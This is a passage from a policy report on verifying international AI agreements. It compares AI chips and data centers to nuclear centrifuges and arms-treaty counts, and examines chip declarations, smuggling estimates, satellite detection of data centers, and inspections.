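| Before the deal, natural uranium only | 9,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 7 months |
| Before the deal, using the stock | 9,000 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 2 months |
| Under the deal | 5,060 | 0.75 | 3,800 | 12 months |
| Under the deal, if newer models were allowed | 5,060 | 4 | 3,800 | 2 months |

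This rough arithmetic matches the one-year estimate from American officials reported in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*. At 1 SWU per machine, the time would be nine months. The last row shows why counting centrifuges would not have been enough. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* puts newer models at 3 to 5 SWU a year, so the deal restricted the model as well as the number, and the surplus machines went into monitored storage. Inspectors also watched the production of centrifuge parts and uranium ore, both of which a secret plant would have needed. NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, lists this monitoring among Iran's obligations.

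The estimates had known margins. In February 2020, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had exceeded its limits, *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard 2020) put breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. It was also clear that the reassurance would fade, because Iran's own plan allowed for better centrifuges in later years. From that plan, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated a breakout time of four months by the deal's thirteenth year.

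A similar calculation for AI would divide the computing needed to train a dangerous model by the number of chips times their speed. The 5,000 SWU needed for a bomb is nearly constant because it depends on physics, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, so training compute becomes a weaker proxy for ability.

### When a wrong number is good enough

Some of these units reassured rivals even though none measured the threat accurately. A rival can correct a wrong number if it knows roughly how wrong the number is and the error stays about the same. Multiplying the number of Russian bombers by 16 worked throughout New START because a bomber's capacity hardly changes. The SALT I count could not be corrected this way because American missiles went from about one warhead each to three or four, and Soviet missiles followed on a timetable that Washington had misjudged.

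Negotiators also chose limits that were easy to check over limits that tracked the threat more closely. Pentagon officials thought American silos would stay vulnerable unless a treaty constrained missile accuracy, but neither SALT nor START limited it. A satellite can photograph a silo, and an inspector can count centrifuges of a known model, but neither can observe how close a missile will land to its target.

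## Can a state declare its stock of AI chips?

AI chips are the part of AI that most resembles Iran's centrifuges. They are machines of known types that do the essential work, and an inspector can count them without knowing what they have produced. Like tanks, they are discrete and costly to make. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and nobody can copy one over a network. Checking a declared total is harder, but few companies can make the chips, so a rival could start with those companies' records.

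### From the lithography machine to the server

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a single package using a process called CoWoS. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale. Other firms build the packages into servers for data centers.

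Each stage leaves commercial records, and a false figure at one stage would not match the figures at the others. For example, Nvidia's B200 chip needs eight stacks of memory, so if the memory makers sold 8 million stacks for it, Nvidia cannot have made more than a million chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar check, comparing the components implied by its estimates of chip sales with outside estimates of supply. Governments with access to the companies' books could check the figures much more accurately than researchers who rely on earnings calls.

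Secret production looks unlikely for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build even when demand far exceeds supply. Outsiders can therefore estimate an upper limit on r, the rate of building in the worst-case formula.

A declared total could go out of date quickly. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A state whose capacity grew at that rate would exceed its declared total by 35 percent after three months and by 230 percent after a year. An annual exchange, which suits tanks, would therefore be too slow for chips. States would need to exchange figures every quarter and probably give notice of large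 deliveries in between.

Negotiators would also have to define an AI chip. Epoch AI counts data-center chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, but leaves out the far smaller number designed by Meta and Microsoft. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards. A minimum speed could help define an AI chip, as gun calibre helps define a tank. But designers can aim just below a threshold, much as navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. Nvidia and AMD have already designed several chips to stay under the limits in American export rules.

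### Who owns the world's chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates to show how much can be learned from public information. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

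The figures are labeled as chips but are almost certainly H100-equivalents. In its work on smuggling, Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these figures come from dividing chip companies' reported revenue among their customers. Nvidia, for instance, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them. This method is good enough to rank the big owners, but it would not satisfy military planners, because the estimates for smaller owners are weak and a military buyer would presumably be one of them.

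The stock has about doubled since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the largest sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

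These national shares come mostly from customs records. The method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips must cross a border to reach their users. But customs categories can mislead. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import, on net, around 15 percent of the world's chip production, yet American records show only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3 percent of the world total. Many of the missing chips presumably arrive inside finished goods, so tracking AI chips also requires tracking servers.

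### Adding different chips together

何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. A count also misses improvements in the chips themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google rose by about 65 percent in number but doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI.

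Epoch AI converts a stock of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This rule is clear, but others are just as defensible. Suppose a state has 50,000 chips of type A, each of which counts as one H100, and 100,000 of type B, each of which counts as 0.4 by arithmetic speed but 0.8 by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The state would declare 90,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed and 130,000 by memory bandwidth.

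| | Chips | H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Type B | 100,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | 90,000 | 130,000 |

A state could honestly declare either total, because training a model and running it are usually limited by different features of a chip. In training, a chip uses each weight it fetches for many calculations, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. When a model writes an answer, it produces one fragment of text at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each fragment. Memory bandwidth is then often the limit, even though the chip can share each fetch among several users. A state that wanted to look modest would declare 90,000, even though a rival worried about large numbers of AI agents would prepare for 130,000.

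Real chips can differ by much more than this. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China under the export rules, has about 15 percent of the H100's 8-bit speed but about 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the H20s that China imported before the United States restricted them in 2025 count as around 220,000 H100-equivalents. By memory bandwidth, the same chips would count as about 1.75 million.

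The ratio between the two measures also changes over time, so a rival could not keep using one correction the way American planners could with Russian bombers. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI has also changed its rule for converting chips, which in an earlier estimate used their 16-bit speed.

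The best remedy is probably for a state to declare how many chips of each model it has, as armies do with tanks. Each rival could then combine the counts into a total, weighting the chips by whatever it fears most. This works for any chip with published specifications. For a secret military design, the state would have to disclose the chip's speed and memory or let rivals test a sample.

### Territory, ownership and control

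Unlike a tank, which belongs to one army, an AI chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. For example, an American cloud company could own 100,000 chips in Malaysia, use 60,000 itself and rent the other 40,000 to a Chinese developer.

| Counting rule | United States | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Ownership | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
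| Control | 60,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

The counting rule can change a country's position a great deal. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that Google holds roughly a quarter of global AI computing power, while the territory of the European Union has less than 5 percent. Counting by owner also leaves out some of the most important users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud companies.

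The best rule depends on what the rival fears. In a war, the host government could seize the chips or cut off their electricity, so territory best indicates who would have them. Control matters more for building models, because a developer can train a model abroad and bring it home as a file. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing abroad, subject to some restrictions, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these rentals.

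In a workable declaration, each state would probably list the chips on its own territory, since only the host can admit inspectors, and name the owner and any large tenant at each site. The tenant's government could report the same rental. Rivals could then compare the two reports, as they compare exports and imports in the UN arms register. Small tenants would go unreported, as would any customer using a shell company, unless cloud companies had to check who their customers were.

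### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have taken so many chips to China that legal sales are not a reliable basis for estimating its total stock. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had acquired legally or made itself another 1.12 million. If the top of the range is right, a Chinese declaration that covered only legal chips could omit more than half of the country's stock.

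Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered cases. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, which gives the figure mild support. But both estimates rely on some of the same cases, and the first depends on a guess that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of the trade.

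Records expose some of the diversion of AI chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear where the other 50,000 went. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

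Beijing could include the smuggled chips in its declaration, since selling them is legal within China, according to Epoch AI. But a list by model and site would show American investigators where to look for the buyers and their suppliers. Beijing would therefore have good reason to leave the chips out unless Washington promised not to use the list that way.

### Tracking new chips

Tracking each chip from the factory would make chips harder to divert. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. In the regime they describe, inspectors follow every new AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging to a monitored data center, and the parties normally refuse transfers to anywhere else. If that works, states need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

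A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and sends back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. This confirms only a rough location, and only while the owner leaves the chip connected. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled or may have broken. Governments might also suspect that a chip able to report its location could report other information.

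If a registry tracks all new production, chips missing from the opening inventory quickly become a smaller share of the world stock. A million missing chips are 5 percent of a stock of 20 million, but after two years of growth at the recent rate, they would be less than half a percent. This is the strongest argument for starting a registry soon, even with a bad opening inventory. However, better algorithms could make those million chips more dangerous even as their share shrinks.

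### Home-made, retired and uninstalled chips

Chips made domestically don't cross a border, so they don't appear in customs records. They are still a small part of the world's supply. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 without access to foreign memory. As long as Huawei needs that memory, outsiders have some way of estimating its production. If Chinese factories learned to make enough high-bandwidth memory themselves, outsiders would lose this method, and inspectors would have to visit the factories.

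A rival has little need to know how many old chips have been retired, because when capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, all the chips that existed three years ago make up only about 3 percent of today's total. A state could, however, report working chips as scrapped and move them elsewhere. Arms-control treaties dealt with the same problem by having inspectors watch weapons being destroyed, and inspectors could also watch chips being shredded.

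New chips that are not yet running are a bigger problem. Chip companies often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are working in a data center. Epoch AI's figures do not adjust for this delay, and they leave out unsold stock. At the recent rate of growth, about a quarter of the world's capacity is less than three months old, so a declaration that excluded chips not yet installed could miss a large share. A declaration could give one figure for installed chips and another for all chips, as New START did for launchers.

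### The totals China already publishes

Several times a year, China's government publishes a national total for what officials call intelligent computing power, meaning computing for AI, as a measure of industrial progress. It usually gives the total in EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second.

| Date | Published total (EFLOPS) | Official source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Industry ministry |
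| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Industry ministry |

The figure for 2024 comes from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) and the one for 2025 from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The two for June 2026 appear in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) and in a report by the Internet Info Agency (2026). *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives the latest total and growth of 146 percent over the year.

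That growth rate implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025, nearly twelve times the published total for nine months earlier. China cannot have installed chips that fast. The ministry most likely began counting a less demanding kind of arithmetic, which chips perform faster. The two official totals for June 2026 also differ by a tenth. A rival with only these announcements would struggle to tell whether China had added chips or changed how it counted them.

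The recent figures are more useful because CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, specifies that the total for March 2026 refers to 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 10^15 such operations per second, so one EFLOPS is about 1,000 H100-equivalents. If the end-of-2025 figure uses the same unit, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at that date. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 million for the same date without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them. These counts are fairly close, given how differently they were made.

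The official and outside figures were further apart by the middle of 2026. A tenth of the 44 million implied by Liang's figures would be about 4.4 million H100-equivalents in China, roughly twice the official totals. Some of those chips may not have been running yet, the official count may be incomplete, or the outside estimate may be too high. A breakdown by chip model would help to explain the difference, but the announcements don't give one. They also don't list owners or mention the armed forces, and they presumably omit capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The government itself may not have complete data. CGTN reports that a national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million of the 1.88 million PFLOPS (1,880 EFLOPS) that China had in March.

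Outsiders treat the Chinese data with caution. Federal Reserve staff (2026) take public figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is thin, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the national total as an open question. China's total can also look misleadingly large when compared with other figures. The South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that the total counts simpler calculations than the supercomputer ranking it is compared with.

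China also publishes its plans. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports a target that China would reach in early 2028 if its recent growth continued, so a rival should not treat it as an upper limit. The United States does not appear to publish a comparable total, and most figures for American compute come from private researchers.

### An upper bound on capacity

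A rival could use an honest total, broken down by model and site, to calculate the most computing a state could do before its next delivery of chips. At the efficiency developers usually achieve, a million H100s can perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in two months, enough for twenty training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The rival could rule out anything above the calculated limit, which might be quite reassuring if the state had few chips.

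For the United States the bound would be very loose, because most of its chips belong to companies and do commercial work. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its own products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI cannot say which of these uses is largest at the big cloud companies. A Chinese planner who assumed that every American chip was available for military work would greatly overestimate the threat. Ignoring the commercial chips would also be a mistake, since an operator can move a chip from ranking advertisements to planning a cyberattack by loading a different model.

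## Can data centers be declared and checked from outside?

One person can carry an AI chip, but a hundred thousand chips need a large building, a large power supply and cooling equipment, all visible in satellite images. This makes data centers easier for a rival to watch than any other part of AI. A state could declare its data centers as a list of sites, and other states could check much of the list without sending inspectors. This works well for large sites but much less well for small ones.

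### What to declare about a site

Arms control has long relied on lists of places, such as the missile bases that Russia and the United States declared under New START. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, also starts from plants that governments have declared. It tracks the declared material from plant to plant and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), also uses inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

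Epoch AI's public catalogue of AI data centers already contains entries much like the declarations a state might file. The table is based on its entry *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which covers one of the world's largest sites.

| Item | Entry for November 2026 | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Abilene, Texas | Satellite images |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Company statements |
| User | OpenAI | Company statements |
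| Power for computers | 824 MW | Cooling equipment, substations, permits |
| Chips | Nvidia B200 and B300, about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents | Estimate from power and likely chip type |
| Building stage | All eight buildings probably running | Repeated images, company statements |

An entry for a missile silo can be much shorter. A silo holds one missile and has no other use, so a rival that knows where it is knows most of what matters. (Coordinates could also help an attacker choose targets, so some governments might refuse to give them.)

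States would have to agree on what counts as one site. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and stand less than about 10 km apart, but that distance is a rule of thumb, and a treaty would need a firmer definition. States would also have to agree on a minimum size. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider a rule that covers every data center above, say, 5 MW. They object that it would include the buildings that run a government's classified networks, along with hundreds of others that contain no AI chips. A minimum number of AI chips would avoid this, but outsiders could not tell from a photograph which buildings exceeded that number.

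### What satellites and permits show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby. In the sharpest commercial images, where each pixel covers 30 cm or less, an analyst can count the fans on each cooling unit. Free images are much coarser, but they are taken frequently and show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs.

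Local permits can provide some of the missing information. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators, which operators often choose to match the site's peak power demand. Some applications include blueprints.

It is harder to tell whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* concludes that one building at a site in Virginia is running, because coloured streaks in the image indicate that its cooling fans were turning. Heat may become a better clue. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* expects images of that quality to show heat from buildings and chillers.

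The same study checked company announcements against the images. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site at Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel did not look nearly complete until August. The study notes that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from a plane showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A foreign government could not rely on getting permission for such a flight, but the study notes that turbines can also be counted by satellite.

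Construction takes long enough to give rivals some warning. The first building at Abilene was running about 16 months after land clearing began, so a rival checking images every few months would have seen the construction more than a year before the building was running. Installing chips is much faster once a building has power and cooling. Epoch AI thinks three months were enough to install about 50,000 in that first building. In the worst-case formula, r is therefore low for new sites but high for a finished building that is still empty. A declaration should report when each building gets its power, even if no chips have arrived.

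### How an analyst turns power into chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. An analyst counts the cooling units, estimates the capacity of each from its type and the number or size of its fans, and works through two formulas:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

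chips = computer power / (power per chip × server and building overhead)

The overhead in the first formula allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. In the second, it covers the other processors, memory and networking that each AI chip needs.

Epoch AI estimated the total power of each Abilene building from six sources, including the cooling equipment, the gas turbines and direct reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. About 103 MW of that goes to the computers. Each B200 chip draws about 1.2 kW, and overhead multiplies that by 1.74, to about 2.1 kW, so a building can hold about 49,000 chips. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, which gives 123,000 H100-equivalents per building and 980,000 for all eight. Epoch AI's own total is 4 percent higher. Oracle has since told investors that six of the buildings provide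 618 MW, which is also 103 MW each.

Few sites have this much evidence. In general, Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. If it estimates a million H100-equivalents, the true figure is probably between 700,000 and 1.4 million, provided the analyst identified the chip correctly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that estimates for Colossus ranged from 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

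The cooling estimates have been accurate where Epoch AI could test them. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, from which the model calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 MW. But Epoch AI had a true cooling capacity for only two cases, and it adjusted the model to fit some of its other reference data, so the method may be less accurate on unfamiliar sites. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause a very large error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not yet cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

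The type of chip is a bigger problem, because satellite images can't show it. The table shows how much computing different sites get per megawatt, using figures from Epoch AI's catalogue and its pages *Google Omaha*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*. The last two sites are in China.

| Site | Power for computers (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
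| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Huawei's Horinger site has 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips compute less per watt. An analyst who assumed that Horinger held the same chips as Abilene would estimate 210,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times the correct number. Epoch AI usually infers the chips from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. That is reasonable for Google or Microsoft, but it could lead an analyst to badly underestimate the capacity of a Chinese site with smuggled Nvidia chips.

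A declared power figure also becomes less informative over time. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 1.7 times its present power but 4.5 times its present computing capacity. Most of the growth in computing capacity would come from better chips, some of which Google could install in buildings that look the same from above. So a rival needs the entry to list how many chips of each model the site has, and can use the power figure to check whether those numbers are plausible.

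### How small a site can outsiders find?

Checking a data center from outside requires knowing where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because large industrial buildings look too much alike. Epoch AI mostly finds sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then uses satellite images to confirm them.

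Epoch AI's catalogue has nevertheless grown quickly. When it opened in November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described the true capacity of these sites as opaque. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an early estimate that the catalogue covered sites with about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. By September 2026 it covered 44 percent of AI computing capacity across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, for 3 December, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of what was missing a year ago was evidently findable, but researchers had not got to it yet. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could still add up to a lot of computing.

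Most of the catalogued sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits and companies report to investors. Chinese officials could therefore check an American declaration from public sources far more thoroughly than American researchers could check a Chinese one. To check Chinese declarations as thoroughly, the American government would have to supplement public sources with its own satellites and other intelligence.

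The best public evidence on how large data centers must be to be detected comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in its test it found every site above 10 MW and missed every site below. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, and that detection gets much harder below that. The reason is again cooling. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a tower beside a small building is suspicious. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

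There is little evidence for the 10 MW limit. Clymer's program missed only the four sites in its sample below 10 MW, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Missing all four is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about half for sites that small. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

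A fixed threshold in megawatts also becomes less useful as chips improve. Ten megawatts of H100s is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but at Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power it is already over 12,000, and at the ratio Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028 it would be nearly 23,000.

Electricity records offer a separate but limited check. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, which use much less at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also run around the clock, however, and American officials have identified 137 mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an electricity company can see a steady load of 10 MW but cannot tell from it that the customer is an AI site. A rival would also need the company's cooperation, or a spy inside it, to see the records.

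These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A government can conceal a data center, and Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide, but say the effect of concealment is very uncertain and needs more study. A hidden site of 100,000 would hold about 0.2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but at the efficiency developers usually achieve, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A site of 10,000 would take ten months. So the hidden amount (h in the worst-case formula) may matter even if it is a negligible share of the total.

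### One building with many uses, one project in many buildings

An analyst who has found a site and correctly estimated how many chips it holds still doesn't know what the chips are used for. The same hall can train a model, answer customers' questions or run agents for an army, and it looks the same from outside in each case. Streaks on the fans show only that the chips are busy. The traffic that distinguishes a large training run stays on the site's internal network, so a rival that watched the cables outside would learn little. The customer may also be unknown, because AI companies often keep their rental details secret.

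Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty, since a centrifuge hall can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But enrichment leaves traces, and IAEA inspectors can take samples that reveal uranium enriched beyond the declared level. Running a model leaves no such residue in the room, so if a state declared what each site is for, rivals could confirm it only with access to the computers.

Distributed training also makes a list of sites harder to use. Developers can spread one training run over several data centers, as Google has already done with Gemini models over its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart consider a run that needs 100,000 H100s and divide it among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the 10 MW threshold. They suppose that splitting the run might cost 30 percent more, which a government determined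 to break an agreement would willingly pay.

Twenty sites also give a rival twenty chances to find one. If it had an independent 10 percent chance of finding each site, it would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. At 2 percent each, that falls to 33 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a design that fools an analyst once will probably fool the same analyst again. And a rival that found one 6 MW site would see a small data center, with no sign that it belonged to a larger project.

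Scher and Thiergart call their review of the research cursory and are unsure how far distributed training will progress. Distributed training matters even if every site is declared, because several sites could work on one model. A rival should therefore estimate a developer's largest run from the combined computing capacity of all the sites the developer can use, not just the largest site. States could help by declaring which sites have fast links between them.

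### What inspectors would add

Inspectors can determine how many chips of each type are inside a data center, which is what satellites leave most uncertain. Scher and Thiergart propose that governments report their sites, keep a registry of the AI chips in each, and let inspectors confirm that a random sample of those chips is there. Their proposal needs no new technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes much the same inspection for American export controls, in which inspectors read serial numbers, check inventory records, and compare both with what the company reported.

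Inspectors need to check only a small sample of chips. If 1 percent of a site's declared chips are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The chance is almost the same whether the site declares 5,000 chips or 500,000. A missing chip is also a clue to hidden sites, because it has presumably been moved elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, partly because a government could probably hide small sites and partly because so few factories make AI chips.

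Checking a sample of declared chips won't reveal undeclared ones in the next room. To find those, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors check a plant against its declared design. In a data center, they would look for hidden rooms large enough to hold undeclared chips. The paper also suggests inspecting suspicious undeclared buildings, using satellites to help choose them. An inspector could tell whether a 5 MW building with ordinary chillers is a cold store or a data center, which satellites cannot do reliably.

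Inspectors can be deceived as well. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives an example of how people can fake an inspection, citing the 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who were accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. A visit also covers only the day it takes place. Where that is not enough, Scher and Thiergart would add cameras to watch the chips, and controls on what crosses the site's perimeter, for which nuclear treaties offer a precedent. Data centers already have security cameras, but a rival would want to install the cameras itself, or at least test them.

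Visiting each of the 96 large sites in Epoch AI's late-November catalogue once a year looks manageable, since states once carried out about 90 inspections a year under the Vienna Document. Small sites are far too numerous for this. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide, most of which probably have few AI chips or none.

Getting permission to inspect a data center is harder than doing the count. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist giving foreign inspectors this much access, and they advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where access would be hardest to get. A government that put them there anyway would probably turn inspectors away, and its rivals could then observe only the outside of the building.

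## Do training compute and pretraining loss stand for capability?

A rival that knows how many chips a state has, and where they are, can calculate the most computation the state could run, but not what it has built with them. A state could reveal part of this by declaring the training compute of each large model. Several governments already use this number domestically to decide which models to monitor. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another number, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Neither measures capability directly, so each helps a rival only as long as it correlates with what models can do.

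### Why regulators chose training compute

Using training compute and pretraining loss to stand for capability rests on scaling laws. Researchers trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. Models with lower loss also tend to be more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this let regulators see who was gathering the chips and energy for a big training run and roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be.

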